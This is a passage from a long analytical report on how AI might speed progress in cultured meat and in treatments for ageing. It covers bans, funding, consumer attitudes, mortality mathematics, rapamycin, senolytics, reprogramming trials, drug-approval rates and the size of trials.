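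Approval usually covers one product made in one way, so a company whose AI kept finding better recipes might have to keep applying. The Californian company Upside Foods first received American approval in 2023. It has since obtained a second approval for a new version of its chicken, according to Framtiden's *UPSIDE Foodsが米国で2度目の認可を得て培養鶏肉を発売、レストランや食堂での提供がスタート* (2026).

Singapore, Israel, Australia and New Zealand have also approved products for people to eat, as AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* reports. The European Union has approved none.

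By spring 2026, eight US states with about 22% of the country's population had banned the sale of cultured meat. Three of these bans are temporary, and those in Texas and Indiana expire in 2027 unless legislators renew them. Italy and Hungary have national bans.

Member states could also block approval across the EU. Four or more can do so if they represent over 35% of the EU's population, and abstentions count as votes against. France and Austria joined Italy in raising safety concerns in 2024, and Romania has considered a ban. Together with Hungary, these countries have about 37% of the population, only slightly above the threshold, and raising concerns is a much weaker step than voting against a product.

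AI could help campaigners spot proposed bans early and find legislators who might change their minds. Farm lobbies can use the same tools.

### Money and failures

Two organisations track investment in cultured meat companies. AgFunder, the parent company of AgFunderNews, is itself an investor.

| Year | Good Food Institute | AgFunder |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $1 billion | $989 million |
| 2022 | $922 million | $807 million |
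| 2023 | $226 million | $177 million |
| 2024 | $139 million | $55 million |
| 2025 | $74 million | $83 million |

The two estimates differ on whether investment in cultured meat recovered slightly in 2025, but both put it more than 90% below its peak. A general slump in start-up funding caused part of the fall. Venture capital as a whole fell by 35% between 2022 and 2023, while investment in cultured meat fell by about 75%, according to the Good Food Institute. AI may have made it harder for cultured meat companies to raise money, since AI companies took roughly half of the world's venture funding in 2025.

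Believer Meats, the company behind the favourable cost study by Pasitka and colleagues, closed in December 2025. It had American approval and a factory designed to make 12,000 tonnes a year, but it had allegedly failed to pay $34 million in construction bills.

GOOD Meat won the world's first approval for cultured meat, in Singapore in 2020, and raised almost $270 million. Its $46 million factory there was due to open in early 2023 but never did. *GOOD Meat’s Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction* (Watson, 2026) reports that officials have seized the equipment, including unused tanks of up to 6,000 litres, under a court order. The auction is due on 15 December. The company's chief executive says it has moved to cheaper, longer-term methods.

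These failures are poor evidence about the biology, because GOOD Meat never switched its tanks on. They better illustrate the risk of building a large factory before anyone has shown that one can make money. Steven Finn, who invests in cultured seafood, told AgFunderNews that approvals are "no longer fundable milestones" and that investors now want to see a product succeed in the market. If so, AI that sped up approvals would not by itself bring investors back.

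Upside may provide such a test. In November 2026 it began supplying Californian restaurants, offices and universities. *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* (Ataman, 2026) reports the company's claims that its meat costs about as much as premium organic chicken and that its 20,000-litre tanks can produce over a million pounds a year. Americans eat around 100 pounds of chicken per person a year, so a million pounds would supply about 10,000 people.

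The product also contains soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of the cells. Suppose a blend sells for $6 a pound, a quarter of it is cells, and the plant ingredients cost $2 a pound. The cells could then cost up to $18 a pound, with nothing left for processing or profit.

Bruce Friedrich, who founded the Good Food Institute, thinks the industry's critics have confused business failures with scientific ones. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), he acknowledges the bans, the slow approvals and the lack of money for factories. But he cites the Dutch company Mosa Meat's claim that it has cut costs 100,000-fold since the first hamburger, which he calculates to be about €8 a pound. An analyst who reviewed five companies' cost projections told him that all five could match or beat farmed meat on price with today's cells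 and growth media, if they had commercial-scale factories.

The fall in cost is impressive, but the first hamburger was a handmade prototype, and almost any factory process would be cheaper. The five projections are harder to rely on, because Believer Meats also had a favourable projection, built a factory and still failed.

If Friedrich is right that the science of cultured meat is nearly done and companies mainly lack factories, research by AI will not help them much. They need cheaper construction and patient investors, which AI might provide indirectly through robots and economic growth. If Humbird's higher cost estimates are closer to the truth, research by AI has much more to contribute, but success is also less certain.

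### Would people buy it at the same price?

In a 2020 experiment, Ellen Van Loo and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans to choose between farmed beef, cultured beef and two plant-based products. At equal prices, 72% of those who chose a product picked farmed beef and 5% picked cultured beef. Moulange and McAuliffe cite several other studies in which many people would choose cultured meat only at a discount. Industry experts told Moulange and McAuliffe that cultured meat must cost no more than farmed meat to succeed.

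Surveys may overstate interest in substitutes for conventional meat, because hypothetical choices are an unreliable guide to real ones. In a study of meals that did not include cultured meat, people chose a meat-free option 59% of the time when the choice was hypothetical, but such meals made up only 36% of actual sales. In a tasting experiment, however, people preferred the burger they believed was cultured, though both burgers were ordinary meat, so the label does not put everyone off, at least once the food is in front of them.

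In a 2024 survey by the Good Food Institute, Americans who were unlikely to try cultured meat gave these main reasons:

- 37% preferred conventional meat
- 36% did not think cultured meat was natural
- 26% wanted to support farmers
- 25% expected to dislike the taste or texture

A better product would address the last reason and perhaps some of the first. It would do little to persuade people who object to how the meat is made or who want to protect farmers. Familiarity may change some minds, as it has with other foods, but that would probably take years.

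AI could also make people much richer. They might then not care whether cultured chicken was cheaper, and they could eat more farmed meat than they do now.

Conventional meat companies can use AI too, and they have far more data and money than cultured meat companies. Moulange and McAuliffe suspect that AI will help cultured meat more, because it has more unsolved technical problems and farmers face the practical constraints of raising live animals, but they admit they cannot prove this. AI could also make it practical to farm species that nobody farms today.

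Ordinary chicken is especially hard to compete with on price. Finn says it can cost as little as about a dollar a pound, and he would rather start with bluefin tuna, which is expensive and difficult to farm. Plant-based meat is another competitor, and its cost is already much closer to that of ordinary meat. The non-profit NECTAR is collecting taste-test data so that AI can predict how recipe changes will affect plant-based products. Companies can make and taste new versions of these products quickly, so AI may improve plant-based meat sooner than cultured meat.

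### Would AGI solve the remaining problems?

A companion argument to the Rethink Priorities study, from March 2026, considers the case that the study leaves out. It holds that AGI would not automatically solve cultured meat, because seven things would all have to happen:

1. Whoever directs the AGI, or the AGI itself, gives cultured meat enough priority.
2. AGI solves the remaining science, such as how to grow whole cuts.
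3. Companies can expand production affordably.
4. Regulators become much faster, or approval is no longer necessary.
5. Governments lift their bans.
6. People choose to eat the product.
7. All of this happens together, and soon enough to help animals.

If each condition had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all seven would be 0.8⁷, or 21%. The author gives a similar example in which five of the conditions have chances between 40% and 95%, for a combined chance of 11%. These numbers only illustrate how steps that are each likely can be unlikely to all happen.

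The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. Seven conditions, each with an 80% chance, could have a joint chance anywhere between zero and 80%, depending on how they are related. A cheap and delicious product would attract customers, investors and political allies at once, which would raise the joint chance. The author points out that it might also frighten farmers into lobbying harder for bans.

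Failure at one step may not be final, either. A legislature that keeps a ban this year can repeal it later. If every condition got a second, independent try, each would have a 96% chance of being met, and all seven together would have a 75% chance. However, second tries take time, which makes the seventh condition harder to meet. The list is also stricter than it needs to be, because cultured meat could replace a lot of farmed meat in California and Singapore even if it stayed illegal in Florida.

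A more fundamental objection is that superintelligence may follow AGI so closely that today's institutions are no guide to what happens next. Even without superintelligence, AI that did most jobs cheaply could cause mass unemployment and transform politics. On this view, it is implausible to assume that regulators and voters will behave as they do now.

The author says the aim was to describe the obstacles so that people could judge for themselves, and accepts that most of the argument fails if superintelligence arrives soon after AGI. But even then, institutions and tastes may change slowly. Societies might insist that humans make the final decisions, and people might want familiar food however rich they become.

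The objection seems strongest for science and production, where a superintelligence with robots could plausibly do in a few years what the industry has failed to do in ten. It is weaker for bans and consumer tastes if people remain in charge. Even if a superintelligence that obeyed elected governments made excellent cultured meat, it could not sell it in Italy until Italy lifted its ban.

Another forum writer treats the technical problem separately and estimates a more than 20% chance that AI will deliver a "technological roadmap" to cultured meat within about 15 years, meaning a method that could match farmed meat on price, taste and convenience. The writer's reasons are that experiments on cells are fairly quick, researchers can work on media, tanks and scaffolds at the same time, and regulation mostly restricts sales, not research. The main doubt is whether AI will also make farmed meat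 cheaper.

The 20% is a guess. It looks cautious after what AI achieved in 2026, although most of those achievements were in fields that don't need laboratories. Even with a complete roadmap, companies would have to build one of the largest new food industries in history, starting from a handful of tanks.

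## What it would take to slow or reverse ageing

Companies can already grow meat from cells, but nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz supplied a way to measure ageing in 1825, when he discovered that an adult's risk of death grows exponentially with age. It doubles about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. His law is:

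yearly risk of death at age t = α × e^(βt)

Here α sets the overall level of risk and β sets how steeply it rises, with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ β. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the law to US men in 2010–2019 with α = 0.000058 and β = 0.085. Their risk of death therefore doubles every 8.2 years, from about 0.17% a year at 40 to 1% at 60 and 5% at 80. After 80, recorded death rates rise more slowly than the law predicts, though errors in the records of very old people may explain part of this.

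### Lower risk or slower ageing

If a treatment halved the risk of death at every age, people of 48 would have the risk that people of 40 have today, and a typical life would be about eight years longer. Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan would add about 70 years. Achieving that only by lowering the risk of death at every age would take 8.75 halvings (70 ÷ 8), a roughly 430-fold reduction. An 80-year-old's yearly risk would then be about 0.01%, well below the 0.07% that Bostrom uses for a healthy 20-year-old. Medicine could hardly achieve this, because much of a 20-year-old's risk comes from accidents and violence.

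Slowing the rise in risk has a much larger effect. The table uses the figures for US men.

| Change | Age that half of men would reach |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Half the risk at every age | 90 |
| A tenth of the risk at every age | 109 |
| Risk doubles half as often, from birth | 147 |
| Risk doubles half as often, from age 50 | 98 |

The last two rows differ by almost 50 years. A drug that halved the speed of ageing would greatly extend the lives of people who took it from childhood, but would give a 50-year-old only about 17 extra years. People who are already old would gain more from reversing ageing. Restoring a 50-year-old to the risk of a 30-year-old would add 20 years, and doctors might be able to repeat the treatment.

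The law also shows why curing a single disease adds little to lifespan. *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics* notes that death rates from most diseases also rise exponentially over a wide range of ages, so a person saved from one disease soon faces a high risk from the others. If a disease caused a quarter of deaths at every age, a perfect cure would add about 3.4 years. Also curing a second disease that caused another quarter of deaths would bring the total to about eight years.

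Public health has so far lowered the risk of death without changing how fast that risk rises with age. *Deciphering death* describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. Death rates in early life differed enormously, but after age 40 the risk doubled about every eight years in all of them.

Some treatments that lengthen animals' lives may also lower only the level of the death rate, not the slope at which it rises with age. Fruit flies live longer on a restricted diet, but the slope stays the same. Flies that switch diets quickly take on the death rate of flies that have always eaten the new one. Cooler temperatures do change the slope, and flies moved to a different temperature keep the effects of the earlier one. So a longer life does not by itself show that an animal aged more slowly. Estimates of the level (α) and slope (β)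 also tend to vary together, and *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* warns that this can make real differences in ageing hard to identify.

### What goes wrong with age

The most popular account is a list. In 2013, Carlos López-Otín and colleagues proposed nine "hallmarks of ageing", which *Targeting the “hallmarks of aging” to slow aging and treat age-related disease* reproduces. In plain terms, they are:

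- damage to DNA
- shorter telomeres, the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes
- changes in the chemical marks that control which genes are active
- proteins that misfold or that cells fail to clear away
- faulty sensing of nutrients
- failing mitochondria, which supply cells with energy
- senescent cells, which have permanently stopped dividing
- exhausted stem cells
- disrupted signals between cells

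The list gives researchers a shared vocabulary and suggests targets for drugs. But several of these changes could result from ageing or from each other. Gems and de Magalhães (2021), in *The hoverfly and the wasp*, note that the older hallmarks of cancer explain how a tumour develops, and find that this list offers no similar explanation of ageing. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* calls reliance on the list a "double-edged sword", because the list reflects its compilers' opinions but influences which research gets funded.

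More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether ageing is mainly damage. On the traditional view, cells accumulate faults faster than they repair them. Natural selection has not eliminated this because most wild animals die young from infection, accidents or predators, so using energy to reproduce spreads genes better than using it for perfect repair.

According to Mikhail Blagosklonny's hyperfunction theory, ageing instead happens because the growth processes that build a young body keep running after they have done their job, and eventually cause disease. *Mikhail ‘Misha’ Blagosklonny’s enduring legacy in geroscience* quotes his comparison of this to a "runaway car without brakes", with damage resulting from the uncontrolled growth. Gems (2022), in *The hyperfunction theory*, connects the theory with the biologist George Williams's older idea that evolution favours genes that help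 early in life even if they do harm later.

A few biologists go further and think ageing is a genetic programme for death. *Integrating cellular senescence with the concept of damage accumulation in aging* makes a good argument against this view. Mutations can break every other genetic programme, so they should sometimes break this one, yet nobody has found an organism in which that has happened.

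The dispute affects how much work remains. If hyperfunction is the main cause, a few drugs that turn down growth signals might slow most of ageing at once. If damage is the main cause, medicine may need a separate repair for each kind. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, has proposed a programme of such repairs called SENS. Both accounts could also be partly right, in different tissues.

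*Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers and found broad disagreement about what ageing is and what causes it. *Open problems in ageing science* (Talay, Belikov and colleagues, 2025) collected 290 suggested problems, selected 100, and used language models to match the candidates to published articles. "Why do we age?" matched 10,808 articles, while the question of which treatments should have priority for human trials matched eight.

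Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, so a treatment for ageing may not require a theory of how ageing works. But without such a theory, researchers have to choose among many candidate treatments mostly by trial and error.

### Rapamycin

Rapamycin, a compound made by soil bacteria from Easter Island, has the best animal evidence of any drug for slowing ageing. Doctors already use it to stop transplant patients from rejecting new organs. It blocks mTOR, a protein that prompts cells to grow when nutrients are plentiful. With mTOR less active, cells build less and may recycle more of their worn-out parts.

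In 2009, a testing programme of the US National Institute on Aging reported that feeding rapamycin to genetically varied mice extended their lives, even though the mice were already about 20 months old. According to *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases*, most scientists had until then thought that treatment so late in life would do little. Lamming (2026) collects the results of this and later studies in *Bench to bedside*.

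| Age at start and dose in food | Gain in median lifespan, males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months, 14 parts per million | 9% | 13% |
| 9 months, 4.7 parts per million | 3% (may be chance) | 16% |
| 9 months, 14 parts per million | 13% | 21% |
| 9 months, 42 parts per million | 23% | 26% |
| 6 months, 42 parts per million every other week, plus trametinib | 27% | 35% |

Trametinib is a cancer drug that blocks another growth signal. In the same study, rapamycin alone added about 17% in both sexes. At least a dozen other groups have tested rapamycin's effect on lifespan in mice, which makes this an unusually reliable result. The largest gain, 43%, is less reliable. The untreated males in that study lived only 509 days, compared with about 800 in most others, so the drug may have compensated for something that was shortening their lives.

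Whether rapamycin slows ageing as a whole is less certain. A detailed study of male mice from one strain concluded that the drug mainly acted against cancer and left the rate of ageing unchanged. Other studies found improvements in the heart, muscles and immune system of old animals. Lamming points out that no one has yet tracked frailty throughout the lives of mice taking the drug, which would help settle the question.

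Results from longer-lived animals are only starting to appear. In preliminary results from a study of 66 middle-aged marmosets, the treated monkeys lived about 15% longer. A trial in pet dogs had enrolled 158 by 2025 and has no results yet.

**Human trials** have been small and short. In one, people over 65 took everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks and then responded better to a flu vaccine. In a later trial, a different mTOR blocker reduced laboratory-confirmed infections but not the number of people who fell ill with symptoms.

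PEARL, a 48-week placebo-controlled trial of rapamycin, found no effect on its main outcome, the fat around the internal organs. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. However, the specially prepared capsules delivered only about a third of the intended dose, so the trial provides little evidence about higher doses. In another recent trial, 40 inactive adults started exercising while taking rapamycin or a placebo once a week. After 13 weeks, those on rapamycin could stand up from a chair fewer times than those on the placebo.

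Rapamycin can also weaken defences against infection and raise blood sugar and blood fats. Some of these effects seem to occur because high doses over long periods disrupt a second group of proteins containing mTOR. Weekly doses may avoid this, but they also block the intended target less. An estimated 18,000 or more people in the United States already take rapamycin in the hope of living longer. Their reports are poor evidence, because they know what they are taking, and those with bad side effects have probably stopped taking it.

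### Removing senescent cells

A damaged cell may permanently stop dividing without dying. This protects against cancer, but *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how these cells send inflammatory signals to their neighbours. Such cells accumulate with age, so removing them might help the remaining healthy cells.

In 2016, researchers at the Mayo Clinic used mice with an added gene that let a drug kill many of their senescent cells. Treatment from the age of one year extended median lifespan by about a quarter. People don't carry that gene, so treating them would require senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells directly. In 2018, the Mayo group gave two senolytics, dasatinib and quercetin, to mice aged 24 to 27 months. The treated mice lived 36% longer than untreated mice, measured from the start of treatment. Because they were already old by then, their total lifespan rose by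 only about 6%.

In the first large test in people, Unity Biotechnology reported in 2020 that injections of a senolytic into arthritic knees relieved pain no better than a placebo. One failed drug does not refute the whole approach, but there are also biological reasons for caution. Senescent cells help wounds heal, and Talay and colleagues list the question of when these cells do good or harm as an open problem.

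### Partial reprogramming

Nearly all the cells in a body have the same DNA. Chemical marks on and around it help determine which genes are active, and so whether a cell works as a skin cell or a nerve cell. These marks change with age. Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state, which largely resets the marks. He shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in medicine for the work.

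A full reset would be disastrous inside the body, because cells would lose their specialised identity and could form tumours. Partial reprogramming stops early, with the aim of returning a nerve cell, for example, to a younger state while it remains a nerve cell. The usual method leaves out c-Myc, a gene that can promote cancer, and switches on the other three reprogramming genes for a limited time.

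In 2020, David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard Medical School gave the three genes to mice with damaged optic nerves. According to 虎嗅网's *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), a Chinese news summary, twice as many nerve cells survived and five times as many nerve fibres regrew. Old mice and mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, also recovered some vision.

Evidence about lifespan is thinner. In 2024, the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that the three genes extended the remaining life of very old mice by 109%. The treated mice lived about 18 more weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice of the same age, so their total lifespan increased by roughly 7%.

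**The first human trial** is under way. Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration in January (Life Biosciences, 2026) and announced its first patient in June. Its treatment, ER-100, works as follows:

1. A doctor injects a harmless virus into the eye. It carries the three genes into the cells whose long fibres form the optic nerve.
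2. The patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline every day for eight weeks, which switches the genes on.
3. The patient stops taking the antibiotic, and the genes should switch off.

In October, Life Biosciences reported on the first three glaucoma patients, all on the lowest dose (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). None had a serious side effect by day 56. The company's *Pipeline* adds that two of the three did better on a visual field test. Each improved by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points tested (a 4-decibel improvement means detecting a light about 2.5 times dimmer). An independent safety board recommended moving to a dose three times as high.

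This is encouraging but very weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no untreated group, the patients knew what they were getting, and scores on this test vary from day to day and can improve with practice. Three patients are also too few to show that the treatment is safe. If it caused a serious side effect in 60% of patients, there would still be a 6% chance of seeing none in three. Cancer, the main worry, could take years to appear. The researchers plan to treat 18 people, follow them for up to five years and finish in 2032, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Tundra Space.

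Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing, says in *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high". He considers the eye a sensible place to start because mistakes there are less likely to kill. The eye is also small and enclosed, and its nerve cells don't divide. Rejuvenating a whole body would mean delivering the genes to many kinds of cell and stopping the process in each at the right moment. Life Biosciences has reported improvements in mice with liver disease, but says it is not currently working on whole-body rejuvenation.

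### Long-lived species and disappointing transfers

Other species show that slow ageing is biologically possible. Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but can live more than 30 years, and their risk of death hardly seems to rise with age. Bowhead whales probably live more than 200 years. But as with Amodei's long-lived turtles, a treatment might not be able to copy these animals' biology in a human adult.

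In laboratory experiments, drugs and diets have changed the lifespans of animals that were already adult. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) argues that the apparent human limit of about 122 years applies only to people who have never had such treatment.

Many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Rapamycin, for example, prevented memory loss in several kinds of mice bred to develop a disease similar to Alzheimer's. But when ten people with Alzheimer's or mild memory problems took a low dose for eight weeks, researchers could not detect the drug in the fluid around the brain, and some markers of the disease and of nerve damage in that fluid rose.

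Laboratory mice also differ from humans in ways that can make a drug look more promising than it is. They live protected from most infections, which hides the harm done by a drug that weakens the immune system. They resist the clogged arteries that kill many people, and a large share of them die of cancer, so a cancer drug can look like a treatment for ageing. Humans already live about 30 times as long as mice, and evolution may have given us some of the changes that help a mouse live longer, in which case a drug that produces those changes would add less to our lifespan.

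### Is radical life extension implausible this century?

Jay Olshansky and colleagues made the best-known case against large gains in a 2024 paper. They analysed deaths between 1990 and 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* summarises their findings.

In the twentieth century, life expectancy in the leading countries rose by about 0.3 years per year, a pace Olshansky's team calls radical life extension. Since 1990, the rise has slowed almost everywhere. At present death rates, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys would reach 100. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in deaths at every age, close to the 8% that the Gompertz formula gives. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, much more than the formula suggests. A life expectancy of 110 would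 require curing most of today's major causes of death.

Later studies also found that gains in life expectancy are slowing. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s, life expectancy there rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019, the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Gains slowed much less in the leading regions, so the other regions have room to catch up. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) traces more than half of the expected slowdown to deaths before the age of five. Those deaths are now so rare in rich countries that preventing more of them adds little to life expectancy.

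Olshansky's analysis is convincing about existing medicine, but it cannot show what would happen if a treatment slowed ageing, because nobody used one during the years it covers, 1990 to 2019. His team accepts this and makes its conclusion conditional on ageing not being slowed. William Mair, a biologist interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), agrees with the paper about the past, but says we cannot tell from past data whether medicine can break the limit. De Grey objects that the paper calls such breakthroughs implausible in its title but gives no reason to think so.

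The paper is most useful here for showing how much a superintelligence would have to do. Better hospitals, healthier habits and cures for a few diseases would probably add a few years to people's lives, or perhaps a decade or two. Larger gains would require changing how people age.

### Longevity escape velocity

In *Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey criticised biologists who expected medicine to extend life by perhaps 30% at most. He thought a modest success would lead to much larger ones, because people who gained 20 years from a first treatment might live long enough to receive a better one.

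Medicine would reach longevity escape velocity if it added at least a year to remaining life expectancy each year. For that to happen, the Gompertz risk of death at each age would have to fall by about 8% a year. The risk would then halve every eight years, cancelling out the effect of growing older. The European gain of 55 days a year for men corresponds to an annual fall of about 1.3%. Progress would have to be more than six times as fast for men and ten times as fast for women. It would also have to help people who are already old, whereas some of the recent gains come from preventing deaths at younger ages.

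Reaching this point would not make anyone immortal, and how much longer people lived would depend heavily on their age when they were first treated. Suppose a treatment made people biologically 20 years younger, they then aged normally, and they could repeat it every 20 years. Based on death rates for US men, a man who started at 60 would move between the risk of death of a 40-year-old and that of a 60-year-old, and would have an even chance of living another 155 years. A man who started at 80 would have an even chance of living only about 32 more years, because his risk of death would never fall below that of a 60-year-old.

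The example also assumes that the treatment works as well the eighth time as the first. Each round would leave some kinds of damage untouched, and these might eventually become the main cause of death. Researchers would then need new treatments for problems that no human has yet lived long enough to develop.

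## How long it takes to test a treatment for ageing, and what AI could save

Amodei's forecast of a doubled human lifespan depends on how quickly researchers can test treatments as well as discover them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he supposed that biologists working without AI would need about 100 years to double the lifespan, and that AI could cut this to five to ten (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). He thought a century would be enough because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so reaching 150 in the next one would be "on trend" (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*).

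The trend is weak evidence, because much of the earlier gain came from saving children. Suppose 30% of babies die at about age one and everyone else lives to 60 on average. Life expectancy is then about 42. Preventing the infant deaths raises it to 60 without any adult living longer, but that gain can't be repeated.

Amodei makes a stronger case for speed. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that AI could make such discoveries ten times as often. He thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because the drugs being tested barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge trial to see the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei therefore expects an excellent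 drug to take about a year. He admits that ageing poses a special difficulty because it happens over decades.

### From idea to approval

The table follows a drug through the American system. The lengths of the three trial phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) and cover nearly 11,000 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023.

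| Stage | Typical length | Share that pass | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Several years | Few | Find targets and design molecules |
| Phase I: safety and dose, in 20–100 people | Several months | 47% | Predict side effects |
| Phase II: signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Up to 2 years | 28% | Choose better targets and patients |
| Phase III: proof of benefit, in 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 55% | Find volunteers and run the trial |
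| Review by the regulator | About a year | 92% | Prepare and check the evidence |

The stages after discovery add up to eight years at most, but the median drug approved in 2025 took ten years to get from its first human test to approval. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) attributes this to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), so AI has not yet made the whole process faster. If discovery and animal tests take another four years, AI that did them instantly would cut the total from 14 years to 10.

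Only 6.7% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. AI could partly offset this by supplying more candidates. If companies tested 34 at once and the failures were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one succeeded. But candidates based on the same mistaken theory of ageing would probably fail together.

AI could also raise the success rate. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs from small companies have recently passed Phase I, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. They did no better in Phase II, and too few have finished Phase III to judge. If 75% of drugs passed Phase I and later phases matched Chancellor's rates, about 10.6% would reach the market.

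The Phase I advantage may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most of these drugs act on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Phase II is the harder test because it shows whether the developers were right about what causes the disease, and researchers still disagree about what causes ageing.

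### Drugs and proteins that AI has designed

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is the closest if it counts as AI-discovered, which people dispute because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The pill succeeded in Phase III, meeting all 44 secondary goals (Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*), and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027.

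Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a better claim. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mainly affects older people. Insilico's AI picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports that the last stage of testing began in July. Success would show that AI can find a useful new target in a disease of old age, but neither drug treats ageing itself.

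A project more relevant to ageing, by OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences, redesigned SOX2 and KLF4, two of the four proteins that Yamanaka used to turn adult cells into stem cells. The natural proteins convert fewer than 0.1% of cells and can take three weeks or more. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the team trained a small language model on protein sequences and used it to design new versions. Over 30% of the SOX2 designs beat the natural protein, compared with under 10% in typical searches. These designs differed from the natural protein by more than 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. Nearly half of the KLF4 designs also improved on the best mixtures found so far.

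The best combinations raised the markers of stem cells more than 50-fold. In cells from three donors over 50, more than 30% showed key markers within a week. The improvement seems real, since it held up with different cells and delivery methods, but the factor of 50 measures how strongly cells show signs of becoming stem cells, not how much younger they become. The factor is also relative to a baseline near zero, because the natural proteins had produced no detectable late markers by day ten.

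There is much less direct evidence of rejuvenation. After a drug broke their DNA, cells with one of the new mixtures had fewer remaining breaks than cells with the natural proteins, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). All of these experiments used cells in dishes. In a living person, stronger proteins might also make it easier to reprogram cells so far that they lose their identity. OpenAI discloses that its chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Retro.

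### How many deaths a trial needs

The most convincing test of a treatment for ageing is whether fewer people die. What matters in such a trial is the number of deaths, more than the number of participants. With two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level takes about:

deaths needed = 31.4 ÷ (ln r)²

Here r is the treated group's risk of death divided by the untreated group's. If the treatment cuts the risk by 20%, r is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. Suppose the trial has 10,000 participants, half of them treated, and their yearly risk of death without treatment is 2%, which is about right for American men of 69. Each year, about 100 people die in the untreated group and 80 in the treated group, so reaching 630 deaths takes three and a half years.

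The wait is slightly shorter in practice because the participants' risk rises as they get older. The next table allows for this, using the Gompertz figures for US men. It assumes that the treatment has its full effect from the first day and that nobody drops out.

| Cut in risk of death | Deaths needed | 10,000 men aged 69 | 50,000 men aged 69 | 10,000 men aged 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 5 months | 1 month | 2 years |
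| 20% | 630 | 3.2 years | 8 months | 11 years |
| 10% | 2,830 | 11 years | 2.7 years | 25 years |

A trial takes much longer if the treatment has a smaller effect, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of deaths needed to detect it. It also takes much longer if the participants are younger, because younger people rarely die, though they have the most to gain from slower ageing.

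More participants shorten the wait but cost more. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*, which uses data from a real trial, estimates that testing one drug in 160 people with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, costs $21.2 million. At about $130,000 a person, a trial with 10,000 people would cost $1.3 billion. A trial that posted pills to healthy volunteers and checked death records would be far cheaper. If recruiting each person cost $3,000 and following them cost $1,000 a year, the trial of a 20% cut in deaths among 69-year-old men would cost about $60 million with 10,000 people and $180 million with 50,000.

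Recruitment also takes time. COSMOS, an American trial of a multivitamin and cocoa extract, enrolled 21,442 older people between April 2016 and March 2018, according to *The overlooked impact of background diet and adherence in nutrition trials*. At that pace, enrolling 50,000 people would take four and a half years, and the larger trial would finish later than the smaller one. AI that found suitable volunteers quickly could save years.

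### Clocks in place of deaths

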